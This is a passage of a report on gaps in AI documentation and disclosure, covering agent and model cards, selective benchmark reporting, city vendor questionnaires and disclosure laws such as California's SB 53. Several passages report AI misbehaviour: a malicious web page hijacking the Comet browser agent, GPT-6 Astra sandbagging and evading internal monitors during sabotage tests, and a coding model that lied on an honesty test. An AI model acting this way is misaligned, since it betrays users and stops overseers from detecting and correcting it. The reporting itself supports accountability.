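The Index covers developers' models, and the gaps are wider for products built on those models. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues searched public information available by the end of 2025 for 45 facts about each of 30 agents. They found nothing in 17% of cases overall. For the eight facts that concern safety, such as evaluations, outside testing and limits on what the agent can reach, they found nothing in 135 of 240 cases (56%).

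Agents for automating work inside companies did worst, with 66% of safety fields empty, compared with 60% for agents that operate a web browser and 44% for chat-based agents. Organisations are most likely to buy the workplace agents, yet their sellers often publish data security certificates instead of tests of what the agent does. Developers published no results from their own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23.

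The four agents with safety evaluations of their own were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Of these, only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields. Agents from the Chinese company Moonshot and from Manus had information in one field each.

The 135 empty fields are unanswered questions. The tests may still have been done, because "None found" means only that no answer was found. Sometimes the documents suggest that a test took place. HubSpot, which sells agents for marketing and customer service, names the firm that tested its system by trying to break into it, but publishes neither the methods nor the results. Results presumably exist, so a buyer can ask for them.

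Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, is a less clear case. Once a user gives it a task, it works without stopping for approval. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside testing of Comet. Security researchers showed in 2025 that text on a malicious web page could make it carry out an attacker's commands. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, so it knew of the danger, but readers can't tell from this research how well Comet itself resisted them, which they would want to know before connecting it to a work email account.

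### Model cards on Hugging Face

Most model cards come from outside large companies. Anyone can post a model on Hugging Face, so a blank section in a model card there is weaker evidence of concealment than a gap in a frontier developer's system card.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest count of model cards, but its data are now several years old. It examined the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022. Fewer than half had a card, but the 32,111 that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which standard sections each card contained.

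| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even a completed section could contain very little information. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the Limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as that the model was not intended for production. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for the whole test set, although Mitchell and colleagues had proposed model cards largely to break such averages down by group.

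Two details of the study suggest that lack of effort caused many of these gaps. Of the 639 cards with a section on environmental impact, 542 had text that matched a template from the software used to build the model. Developers left the section in when a tool wrote it for them. And when a Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, each took about 40 minutes, so most of the information can't have been secret. Liang and colleagues also found that downloads rose moderately after the new cards appeared, so the original developers were apparently missing a small benefit.

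Model cards in later samples look more complete. The *AI Transparency Atlas* examines 100 Hugging Face cards and rates their coverage of 11 subjects as detailed, mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, though many of these entries were superficial. About 60% mentioned bias or unsuitable uses, and about 20% mentioned interpretability (how the model reaches its outputs). Because the sample was small and the categories were different, these figures don't prove that cards improved after 2022.

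The Atlas also found 947 different section names in those 100 cards, including 97 for usage information alone. Searching for a standard heading will therefore miss some of the relevant information.

By January 2026, 498 of the 500 most downloaded models had a card of some kind, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Safety-specific fields appeared in 376 cards, but only 106 cards referred to an acceptable use policy. The safety sections often included a warning that the model might produce harmful content, but no description of how anyone had tested the model or the conditions under which it failed.

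The number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety and governance information these 500 cards contained, while who developed the model mattered much more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that readers' demand will fill the gaps. Chae and colleagues also point to an omission specific to this setting. Many open models are trained on the outputs of other models, but their cards rarely disclose this in a standard way. A company that builds on such a model can't tell where the model's tendency to refuse or comply with requests came from.

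### Long system cards and what they lack

Frontier developers documented their models at length in 2026. In *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) gathered 22 model and system cards and related material, totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged around 30,700 words. Yet developers often reported different tests, and even on the same benchmark they might use different versions, give the model different tools or let it reason for longer. A buyer can therefore read two of these documents in full and find few results that compare the models directly.

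Buyers and auditors can't rely on a completeness score alone, because it depends on which items are checked. The Atlas puts xAI among the best-documented developers, at about 80%, but the Transparency Index by Wan and colleagues puts it joint last, with 14 points out of 100. The two projects examined different models, and the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to risks and safety tests, while a third of the Transparency Index concerns data, computing and other inputs. The Atlas also relied on language models for its scoring, and automated checks can miss omissions. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) points out that a field with accurate but incomplete content can pass validation.

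Many safety results are also published without the information readers need to judge them. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safeguards. To evaluate that figure, a reader needs the prompts, the rules for deciding what counts as a refusal, and the exact version of the model. Developers typically withhold the prompts and don't supply the rules. Security concerns can justify withholding the prompts, but they hardly justify leaving out the scoring rules, and a lenient rule could make a poor result look good.

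Documentation can also leave unclear whether customers are using the version that was tested. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied nine developers that sell access to their models over the internet. Seven published numerical safety results, but only five documented a fixed version name that customers could request, and only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently refers to. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a customer was the one in the safety evaluation. DeepSeek, for instance, has used the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind it several times.

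For that study, one person did the scoring and a second checked the evidence, both using only public information. The developers may well have internal records that connect each evaluation to a version. Without access to those records, a customer can read a complete and accurate system card and still not know whether it describes the model they are paying for. Outsiders could test the current version, but six of the nine developers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that may discourage such testing.

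### Choosing which scores to publish

Buyers often have to decide when the developer's own figures are almost all they have. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) observes that developers report most benchmark scores for leading models, and that independent checks arrive weeks or months after release. Until then, buyers see the scores the developer selected, usually without knowing how many it chose from.

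*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents selective omission on Chatbot Arena, a website that publicly ranks models using visitors' votes for the better of two unnamed models' answers. A handful of companies could privately test several variants of a model before release and retract scores they didn't want. Meta tested at least 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if every score is genuine. A model's rating depends on which visitors happen to vote, so two equally good variants will get slightly different ratings. Suppose that 27 variants all have a true rating of 1,400 and that chance moves each measured rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 27 ratings will on average be about 2 standard deviations above the true rating. The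 company can therefore expect to publish a rating of about 1,420 for a model whose true rating is 1,400.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The effect on a ranking can be larger than one would expect from these numbers. If a competitor has an equally good model but tests it only once, there are 28 scores, each equally likely to be the highest. The company with 27 variants therefore comes out ahead 27 times out of 28, or about 96% of the time, and a reader who sees only the two published ratings will conclude that this company's model is better.

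The example assumes that the variants are equally good, so none of the gain is real. Real variants differ, and a company that tests 27 of them will also tend to find one that is truly better. More votes reduce the noise, and a fresh round of voting on the chosen variant would remove the inflation. Readers therefore can't work out how much Llama 4's rating gained from the number 27 alone. Extra data from Chatbot Arena is another advantage. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that even a limited amount can improve a model's performance on a related test by up to 112% in relative terms. This problem is closely related to train-test overlap, which outsiders can sometimes detect by testing the model.

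The same arithmetic applies whenever a developer runs a benchmark with several prompts, tools or settings and reports the best result in a system card. The card leaves out how many versions and settings the developer tried and whether it retested the best one. The developer could disclose both in one sentence without revealing anything about how it built the model.

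## What do vendors leave out when a buyer asks them directly?

The GovAI Coalition began because companies hesitated to answer when staff in San José, California, asked them how their products handled privacy and data. According to *Government AI Coalition*, the group's web page on its history, other agencies had the same problem, and about 50 of them met in November 2023 to act together. By August 2025 the coalition had more than 850 member agencies. Its FactSheet has 23 open questions for each vendor, so the completed forms show how much a buyer learns by asking.

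Vendors often say little about how well their product works. In a paper published in April 2026, Kuehnert and colleagues examined 39 completed forms. The form asks for performance results, but 21 of the 39 gave none.

### How the researchers scored the answers

Vendors had submitted the 39 forms by October 2025. Some were public and others had restricted access. The products included chatbots for residents, software for reviewing permit applications and tools for detecting urban blight. Vendors type their answers into open text boxes, so they decide how much to write.

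Two researchers with expertise in AI evaluation scored the forms using four categories from a rubric by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group: intended use and limits, governance, training data, and evaluation. For each category, they read only the answers where a vendor could be expected to give that information, and considered those answers as a group. They scored independently, then settled disagreements by discussion.

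The rubric scores answers from 1 to 3. For performance, a vendor gets 1 if it says nothing about testing or offers only reassurance, and 2 if it gives partial information, such as a result with no method. To get 3, it must give the method and results, say who ran the tests, and explain when it will update and retest the system. The score measures how much a reader can learn from an answer, so a vendor with a poor product or made-up results could still get 3.

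Kuehnert and colleagues also interviewed 19 people for 60 to 90 minutes each, nine of them from vendors and ten from public agencies.

### What the 39 forms contained

Vendors were best at explaining their products' intended use and limits, for which 16 of the 39 got full marks. None got full marks on performance. On training data, seven got full marks, ten got a 2, and 22 got the lowest score.

| What the form gave about performance | Number of forms |
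|---|---|
| At least one result | 18 |
| A metric, but no number | 18 |
| Neither | 3 |

The form's design may partly explain the large middle group. Its performance box has three questions: what the metrics are, what the current level of performance is, and how a user can monitor performance after deployment. A vendor that names only word error rate has answered one of the three, and a reviewer who checks only that the box is filled in will probably accept the answer.

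Some vendors answered with a different kind of number. One reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90 percent. An agency would want to know that, but also how many mistakes the faster reports contain.

When vendors reported accuracy, they described the test data only as "internal" or "proprietary", if at all. None used a public dataset. An agency therefore couldn't repeat the test, or tell whether a product with 90% accuracy was better than one with 80% or had just been tested on easier questions.

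One vendor of an internal chatbot reported that 79.5% of the chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%. The researchers gave this response a 2. Another vendor's response was less informative and got a 1. It claimed "high accuracy" for an internal chatbot based on internal tests and customer feedback. A hurried evaluator could easily prefer the second product, because only the first vendor admitted that about one answer in five fell short. Players in the Harvard experiment made a similar mistake when they guessed too high after a sender stayed silent.

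The training data answers varied in the same way. One vendor wrote that it had used "tens of thousands of images" but didn't say what they showed. Another gave a more useful answer, saying it had trained its permit-review tool on past project files from municipal permitting departments. But it didn't name the municipalities, so a city with unusual building rules still wouldn't know whether the files resembled its own. A vendor of writing software explained that it used a random sample of text from free, non-business accounts after removing identifying details. That answer got full marks, and it is hard to see what a competitor could gain from it.

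### How far the sample can be trusted

These vendors chose to join the GovAI Coalition's vendor registry, for which they had to pledge to complete the FactSheet, keep it up to date and share information proactively. Vendors that avoid such groups may disclose even less. But joining also requires a completed form, and the coalition checks mainly that nothing is blank, so a vendor that only wants to join has little reason to write more than the minimum.

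Publicity could bias the results in the other direction. Vendors expected competitors to read their answers, and some might have told a single buyer more in private. The published scores combine public and restricted forms, so they don't show how much difference this made.

The scores also involve judgement. CDT did not design its rubric for a form with 23 separate questions, and other researchers might have matched the questions to the categories differently. The paper reports both 22 and 21 as the number of forms with the lowest score on evaluation. The count of missing results is the firmest finding, because it is easier to tell whether a number is missing than to judge the quality of an answer. But that count covers one coalition of American public agencies and can't be read as a rate for AI vendors in general.

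### The reasons vendors gave

In the interviews, vendors worried about who else would read the form. American public-records laws let outsiders request documents a government holds, and one vendor complained that "everything's FOIAed", referring to the federal Freedom of Information Act. The coalition also publishes completed forms in a searchable registry. Small companies worried most, since they often have no legal or compliance staff to advise them on what is safe to write.

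Vendors most wanted to protect their methods, such as the instructions they give a model, their internal rules of thumb and the way they adapt a model to a task. "That's our edge," one said. They also mentioned legal risk and feared that readers might misinterpret what they disclosed.

Many vendors saw the form as an advertisement. One wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product, and another wanted more room to explain how it differed from the competition. A finance specialist at one city said they cared only about how the AI solved the problem, not how it had been programmed. A promotional answer may give that reader what they want, but a privacy officer at the same city would need something else.

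Other vendors could not answer because they know little about the underlying model's training data, licences or inner workings.

### Unwilling or unable?

Each of these reasons can explain some gaps but not others, which becomes clearer when one asks who could supply the missing fact.

| Missing fact | Who could supply it | What may stand in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Data used to train the underlying model | The developer | The vendor doesn't know |
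| Data used to adapt the model to the product | The vendor | Secrecy, or customers' rights over the data |
| How often the finished product makes mistakes | The vendor, by testing it | The cost of testing, or a bad result |
| Results on a public dataset for the task | Nobody, if no such dataset exists | A lack of shared tests |
| Whether the vendor will train on the buyer's data | The vendor | The vendor doesn't want to say or to commit itself |

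A vendor can put 500 residents' questions to its own chatbot and count the wrong answers, even if it knows nothing about how the developer trained the model. Ignorance about the underlying model therefore explains many poor answers on training data, but very few of the 21 missing performance results. Secrecy about methods doesn't explain the missing results well either, because an error rate reveals almost nothing about how a company wrote its instructions. A vendor with a real secret could share the details confidentially.

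The two main remaining possibilities are that the vendor tested the product and withheld the result, or that it never ran a proper test. The forms don't show which happened, and Kuehnert and colleagues decline to infer motives from the text. Lack of resources is a plausible explanation for some vendors. Eight of the nine vendor interviewees worked for organisations with 50 or fewer people, and one of those organisations had only one.

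Vendors' inability to answer is real, but it usually results from another company's decision not to disclose information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index found that most developers disclose little about their training data. Vendors that build on those developers' models therefore have little to pass on. American healthcare organisations face the same difficulty. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from HSCC, a council that represents the health sector, describes growing gaps in disclosure that make risks along the AI supply chain hard to manage. It recommends tracing where data came from and which third-party components a product contains.

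A vendor that doesn't know a fact can direct the buyer to the company that does. The GovAI Coalition's form could do more to encourage this, because it calls for only a "general description" of the model and gives "large language model" as an example. A vendor can repeat those three words without naming the developer or version, and the agency then can't look up the right system card. Several interviewees suggested a standard list of common foundation models for vendors to choose from, since so many vendors use the same ones.

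### How questionnaires fit into city purchasing

A questionnaire can only help if the vendor receives it before the city buys. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Three of the researchers also worked on the FactSheet study, so the two papers are not entirely independent, but this one looks at purchasing from city employees' perspective.

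In a full competitive purchase, the city publishes its requirements, vendors send written proposals, and staff score them before negotiating a contract. Some cities added questions from the FactSheet during this process, usually the ones they thought most important.

Many AI products never go through this process. Employees can use free tools or buy cheap ones with a city purchasing card. Companies and universities donate products, and a city can adopt a contract that another government negotiated. Vendors also add AI features to software that the city bought years earlier. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities by such routes, though the share is uncertain because they relied on interviews rather than a count of purchases. Still, a city that attaches its questionnaire only to formal bids will clearly miss many products. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate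 AI review, partly to catch these cases.

When cities did ask, vendors often refused to complete a FactSheet or answer questions in a bid, and many cited intellectual property as the reason. City employees said they could not get accuracy figures for different demographic groups, information about copyrighted training material, or a statement of whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data. A vendor may not know about the copyrighted material, but it almost certainly knows what it plans to do with the city's data.

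Cities that didn't ask fared worse because vendors tended not to volunteer basic information. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk that it would give residents false answers.

Buyers did not always understand the answers they got. A privacy specialist described asking vendors for their R-squared value, which measures how much of the variation in the data a statistical model explains, but having no idea what counted as a good one. The city needed someone who could say what accuracy or error rate was acceptable, and the available templates deliberately leave that decision to each buyer.

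The outcome of a refusal depended on who had the authority to stop the purchase. One vendor told a city that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". That answer was unacceptable under city policy, and the official in charge cancelled the purchase. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI products could only advise, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor hadn't met the city's standards.

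### Hospitals and private companies

No comparable study appears to have scored the questionnaires that AI vendors complete for hospitals or private companies. Related evidence, mostly from healthcare, covers what buyers want and how vendors respond.

*The role of procurement frameworks in responsible AI innovation* (Evans, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop about AI purchasing in Britain's National Health Service. Vendors were sometimes reluctant to include information they considered commercially sensitive in bids, and buyers sometimes took this as evasion. Vendors complained that buyers altered the national forms to suit their own view of risk and didn't share the changes with one another, so a small company might have to answer slightly different questions for every hospital. The paper draws on notes from one workshop, so it can't show how often either problem occurs.

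In the United States, the Health AI Partnership, a collaboration based at Duke University, has published a list of what hospitals should ask and vendors should disclose. Mark Sendak, a physician who helped write it, said several institutions had already begun their own assessments because vendors' information was "insufficient for procurement decisions", according to Healthcare Innovation's *Collaborative Develops AI Vendor Disclosure Framework*. He thinks a model card is a useful summary for clinicians but far too brief for buyers. Hospital staff in a European interview study, *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, wanted to know how good an algorithm is, what data went into it and how the vendor validated it, the subjects on which the FactSheets were weakest.

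*A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* covers what veterinary AI vendors publish rather than what they tell a buyer. It found that 36.8% of vendors of imaging tools reported specific accuracy figures, compared with 2.1% of vendors of generative and "ambient" tools, which work in the background. A higher share of the FactSheets, 18 of 39 (46%), included some kind of performance result. The products and the scoring differ too much to be sure that asking vendors directly explains the higher rate.

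Private companies are standardising their questions too. A press release on Business Wire announced a common AI Vendor Assessment Framework, with contributions from firms in finance, healthcare, retail and other industries. One participant praised it for replacing repetitive or irrelevant questions. The press release contains no evidence on whether vendors answer the new questions more fully.

### A way to start a conversation, or a basis for a decision?

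Kuehnert and colleagues say that agencies want the FactSheet to help them judge quality, while vendors want it to help them sell. The researchers think a voluntary form that outsiders may read is a poor guide to quality, and argue that it works better as the start of a relationship in which the vendor explains more over time. Ravit Dotan, one of the researchers, goes further in TechBetter's *New research*, advising agencies not to expect everything at the outset and to judge a form by whether it is informative enough to begin a conversation.

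A privacy specialist at one agency recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it knew the question "wasn't a 'gotcha'". One city that Johnson and colleagues studied learned from a drone company where the company's autonomous system was inaccurate, and wrote its rules to keep the drones out of those places. Even a vague answer can suggest what to ask next. When a vendor writes that it manages bias through mandatory human review, the agency can ask who the reviewers are and how often they overrule the system.

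These are individual cases, though. Neither study compared purchases where the agency followed up with those where it didn't, so nobody knows how often agencies get missing information by asking again. Johnson and colleagues also heard more stories about uncooperative vendors than helpful ones.

The advice is hardest to follow for a buyer who must decide from documents alone. Suppose the city choosing transcription software for its emergency line receives a form that lists word error rate but gives no figure. The city now knows which number to request, so the form is useful as the start of a conversation. But the city can't base a decision on it, because the error rate could as easily be 24% as 4%. Even if the vendor has a good reason for leaving the figure out, the city still won't know whether the software can take down an address correctly.

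In a formal competition, a buyer may eliminate vendors before speaking to them. One city in the purchasing study had ten evaluators score each written proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then invited the top three vendors to give a live demonstration. A vendor with a polished but empty answer could reach the top three, while one that disclosed an error rate of 20% might not. Kuehnert and colleagues recognise this danger and recommend that agencies not rely on the form for technical evaluation and that the coalition not award a quality certificate based on it alone. They also propose independent audits, trials and tests, which a small town may struggle to afford.

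The cities also had to sign a contract before they could use a paywalled product, and they seldom renegotiated afterwards. Several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five phone calls. A relationship that is supposed to produce fuller answers over time is of limited use to a buyer that has already committed itself.

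## Does a legal duty to disclose stop omissions?

In the United States, the general law against deception often doesn't help a city that can't get an error rate from a vendor, because it deals mainly with what sellers say and leaves them fairly free to say nothing. Legislators and regulators have therefore created specific duties to disclose for the largest AI developers, employers that screen job applicants with software, and makers of medical devices. Companies subject to these duties still leave out a great deal, and sometimes the law allows it.

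### Silence and half-truths in American law

The clearest recent ruling on the difference is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41%.

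Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids false statements of material fact and also forbids leaving out facts needed to keep the "statements made" from being misleading. Moab pointed out that a separate regulation required Macquarie to disclose known trends likely to affect its income. The Court held unanimously that breaking that regulation was not enough, and that an investor suing under Rule 10b-5(b) must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The rule covers half-truths but not what the Court called pure omissions, where a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no special significance.

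Moab argued that investors know what companies must report, so they take silence to mean there is nothing to report. The Court replied that accepting this argument would turn a rule against fraud into a general rule about disclosure. Many readers of AI documents probably draw the same conclusion from silence as Moab's investors.

A city buying software is not an investor and couldn't sue under this rule, but the distinction is useful for reading any system card. If a developer writes that outside experts spent 200 hours testing its safeguards but leaves out that they broke through on the first day, that is a half-truth. If the card doesn't mention outside testing at all, leaving out the failure is a pure omission. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the developer to drop the subject instead of describing part of it, which could make the card legally safer but less informative.

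Legislators can penalise silence if they say so explicitly. The Court contrasted Rule 10b-5(b) with Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement they file before selling shares. It also noted that the US securities regulator can still enforce its own disclosure rules, even where investors can't sue.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices, has somewhat wider powers. Its 1983 policy statement on deception covers omissions that are likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. In *International Harvester* (1984), the Commission decided that pure omissions are not normally deceptive, but it found that the company had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers properly that hot fuel could spurt from its tractors. The FTC can therefore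 act against some omissions, but to prove unfairness, it must show substantial harm that customers couldn't reasonably have avoided.

*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) reported that the FTC was investigating possible consumer protection violations at both companies. The FTC reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These inquiries could show how the FTC treats omissions by AI developers, but opening an inquiry doesn't mean it has found a violation.

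### What California requires, and what it lets developers redact

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. According to Ziosi (2026) in *Trust but Verify*, the law relies on AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it because they hold much of the relevant expertise, and it gives public bodies powers to verify what the companies say.

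The heaviest duties fall on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow that framework. Catastrophic risks are those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They include help with making weapons, serious cyberattacks without human oversight, and models that evade human control.

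When such a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report must summarise the catastrophic risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law separately bans materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about compliance with the framework, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

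Some information goes only to the state. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, so buyers can't obtain them that way.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Such a description is close to the answer status "tested and withheld", since readers learn that the information exists. But the rule only covers text that a developer wrote and then removed, so a result that nobody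 wrote up leaves no mark in the published report.

Only the Attorney General can seek these penalties, which are up to $1 million per violation. The Attorney General must also show what the developer promised, which can be difficult when the developer wrote the promise.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic's was highest at 34%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would have scored 51%, so the low scores are not entirely due to strict criteria. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important actions, including whether to pause development. Stelling and colleagues also noted that it was legally unclear what would count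 as violating a framework under SB 53, a question soon raised by two disputes over OpenAI's releases.

### The dispute over missing risk tiers

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is both the company's SB 53 framework and its public summary for European regulators. It covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three risk tiers for every category except harmful manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory.

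In September the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law, SB 53, at least three times. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had assigned no tiers to the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections matching the four categories and didn't mention the tiers. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said companies may choose their own rules under the law but must then follow them.

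OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and said it publishes its findings in system cards and safety frameworks. It said its older Preparedness Framework, the internal system it uses to rate dangerous capabilities, remained the foundation of its approach. The newer document explains how those practices meet particular regulatory requirements. OpenAI had described the relationship between the two documents similarly when it published the new framework.

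How much a reader loses without a tier depends on the category, and for cyberattacks the loss is small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "Critical", the highest level in the Preparedness Framework. It says Astra, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Tier 3 in the newer framework has almost the same description, so a careful reader can convert one rating into the other.

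OpenAI had not defined tiers for harmful manipulation. It argues that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 doesn't cover manipulation in general, so the lack of tiers is weak evidence that OpenAI violated the law.

Omitting loss of control is the hardest to excuse because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't assess it, so readers have no equivalent rating to convert. In the newer framework, a model reaches Tier 2 if it performs roughly like a human expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection across various tests, including monitoring of the reasoning it writes out while working (its chain of thought). At Tier 3, monitoring can no longer reliably detect whether the model is evading human control.

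The Astra card contains worrying evidence on this question. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor could. When testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past internal monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions. Whether "sometimes" is close enough to "reliably" to put the model in Tier 2 is a judgment call, and OpenAI does not give its judgment in the card.

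The wording of the framework supports both sides. OpenAI wrote that it uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that its loss-of-control tiers remain exploratory except for risks from AI self-improvement. It did not expressly promise to include a tier in each system card. But it wrote that it reviews the tiers for each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. It records the results of its assessments in a model report, which it describes as the transparency report required in California. If staff assigned a tier for loss of control, there is a good argument that it belonged in a published report. If they didn't, it is unclear what they reviewed. OpenAI's reply to Forlini doesn't make clear whether they assigned one.

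By 29 September, OpenAI had updated the Astra card several times, correcting some health scores and adding appendices on other products, but no new risk tiers appear in the card's change log. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, still groups its capability assessments under biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. As of early December, no regulator or court appears to have publicly ruled on the allegation.

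### The earlier dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The watchdog argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

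Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that OpenAI disagreed about what it had promised. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, but admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect measures and its own experts' judgement.

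Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and thought the wording was clear. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before releasing the model. California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

OpenAI published its interpretation in February, which gave critics something specific to challenge, but in September the conclusion itself was missing. Both disputes were hard to resolve because OpenAI had written the rule, assessed its own model and decided whether the rule applied.

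Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written on behalf of the Midas Project, gives one side's account of examples from other developers. In August 2025, before SB 53 became law, xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, saying that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

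Google had promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied because the mode ran on the older model. It later added that it had run further safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model.

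According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic instead published a thinner compliance framework that had risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. Its more detailed safety policy remained voluntary. If Gallagher is right, SB 53 gave a relatively careful company a reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce.

### When employers decide whether the law applies

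New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a more specific duty. It covers software that substantially helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must obtain an independent bias audit, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

The city specifies the main calculation, called the impact ratio. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. If a tool selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination.

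For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators examine 391 employers and record what a job applicant could find. Only 18 employers (4.6%) had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it but decided that it didn't influence hiring enough to count. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its score is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other factor or can overrule human judgement. Applicants can't see whether an employer uses such software or how much it influences hiring. The researchers called their result "null compliance" because a missing audit could mean that the employer had ignored the law or that the law didn't apply.

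Nearly all the audits that employers posted had impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean most tools treat groups fairly equally. But employers with bad results also had a reason to conclude that the law didn't cover their software, and Wright and colleagues suggest that employers' discretion may explain the pattern. The law could therefore leave the public seeing mostly good results, even though it was meant to expose bad ones.

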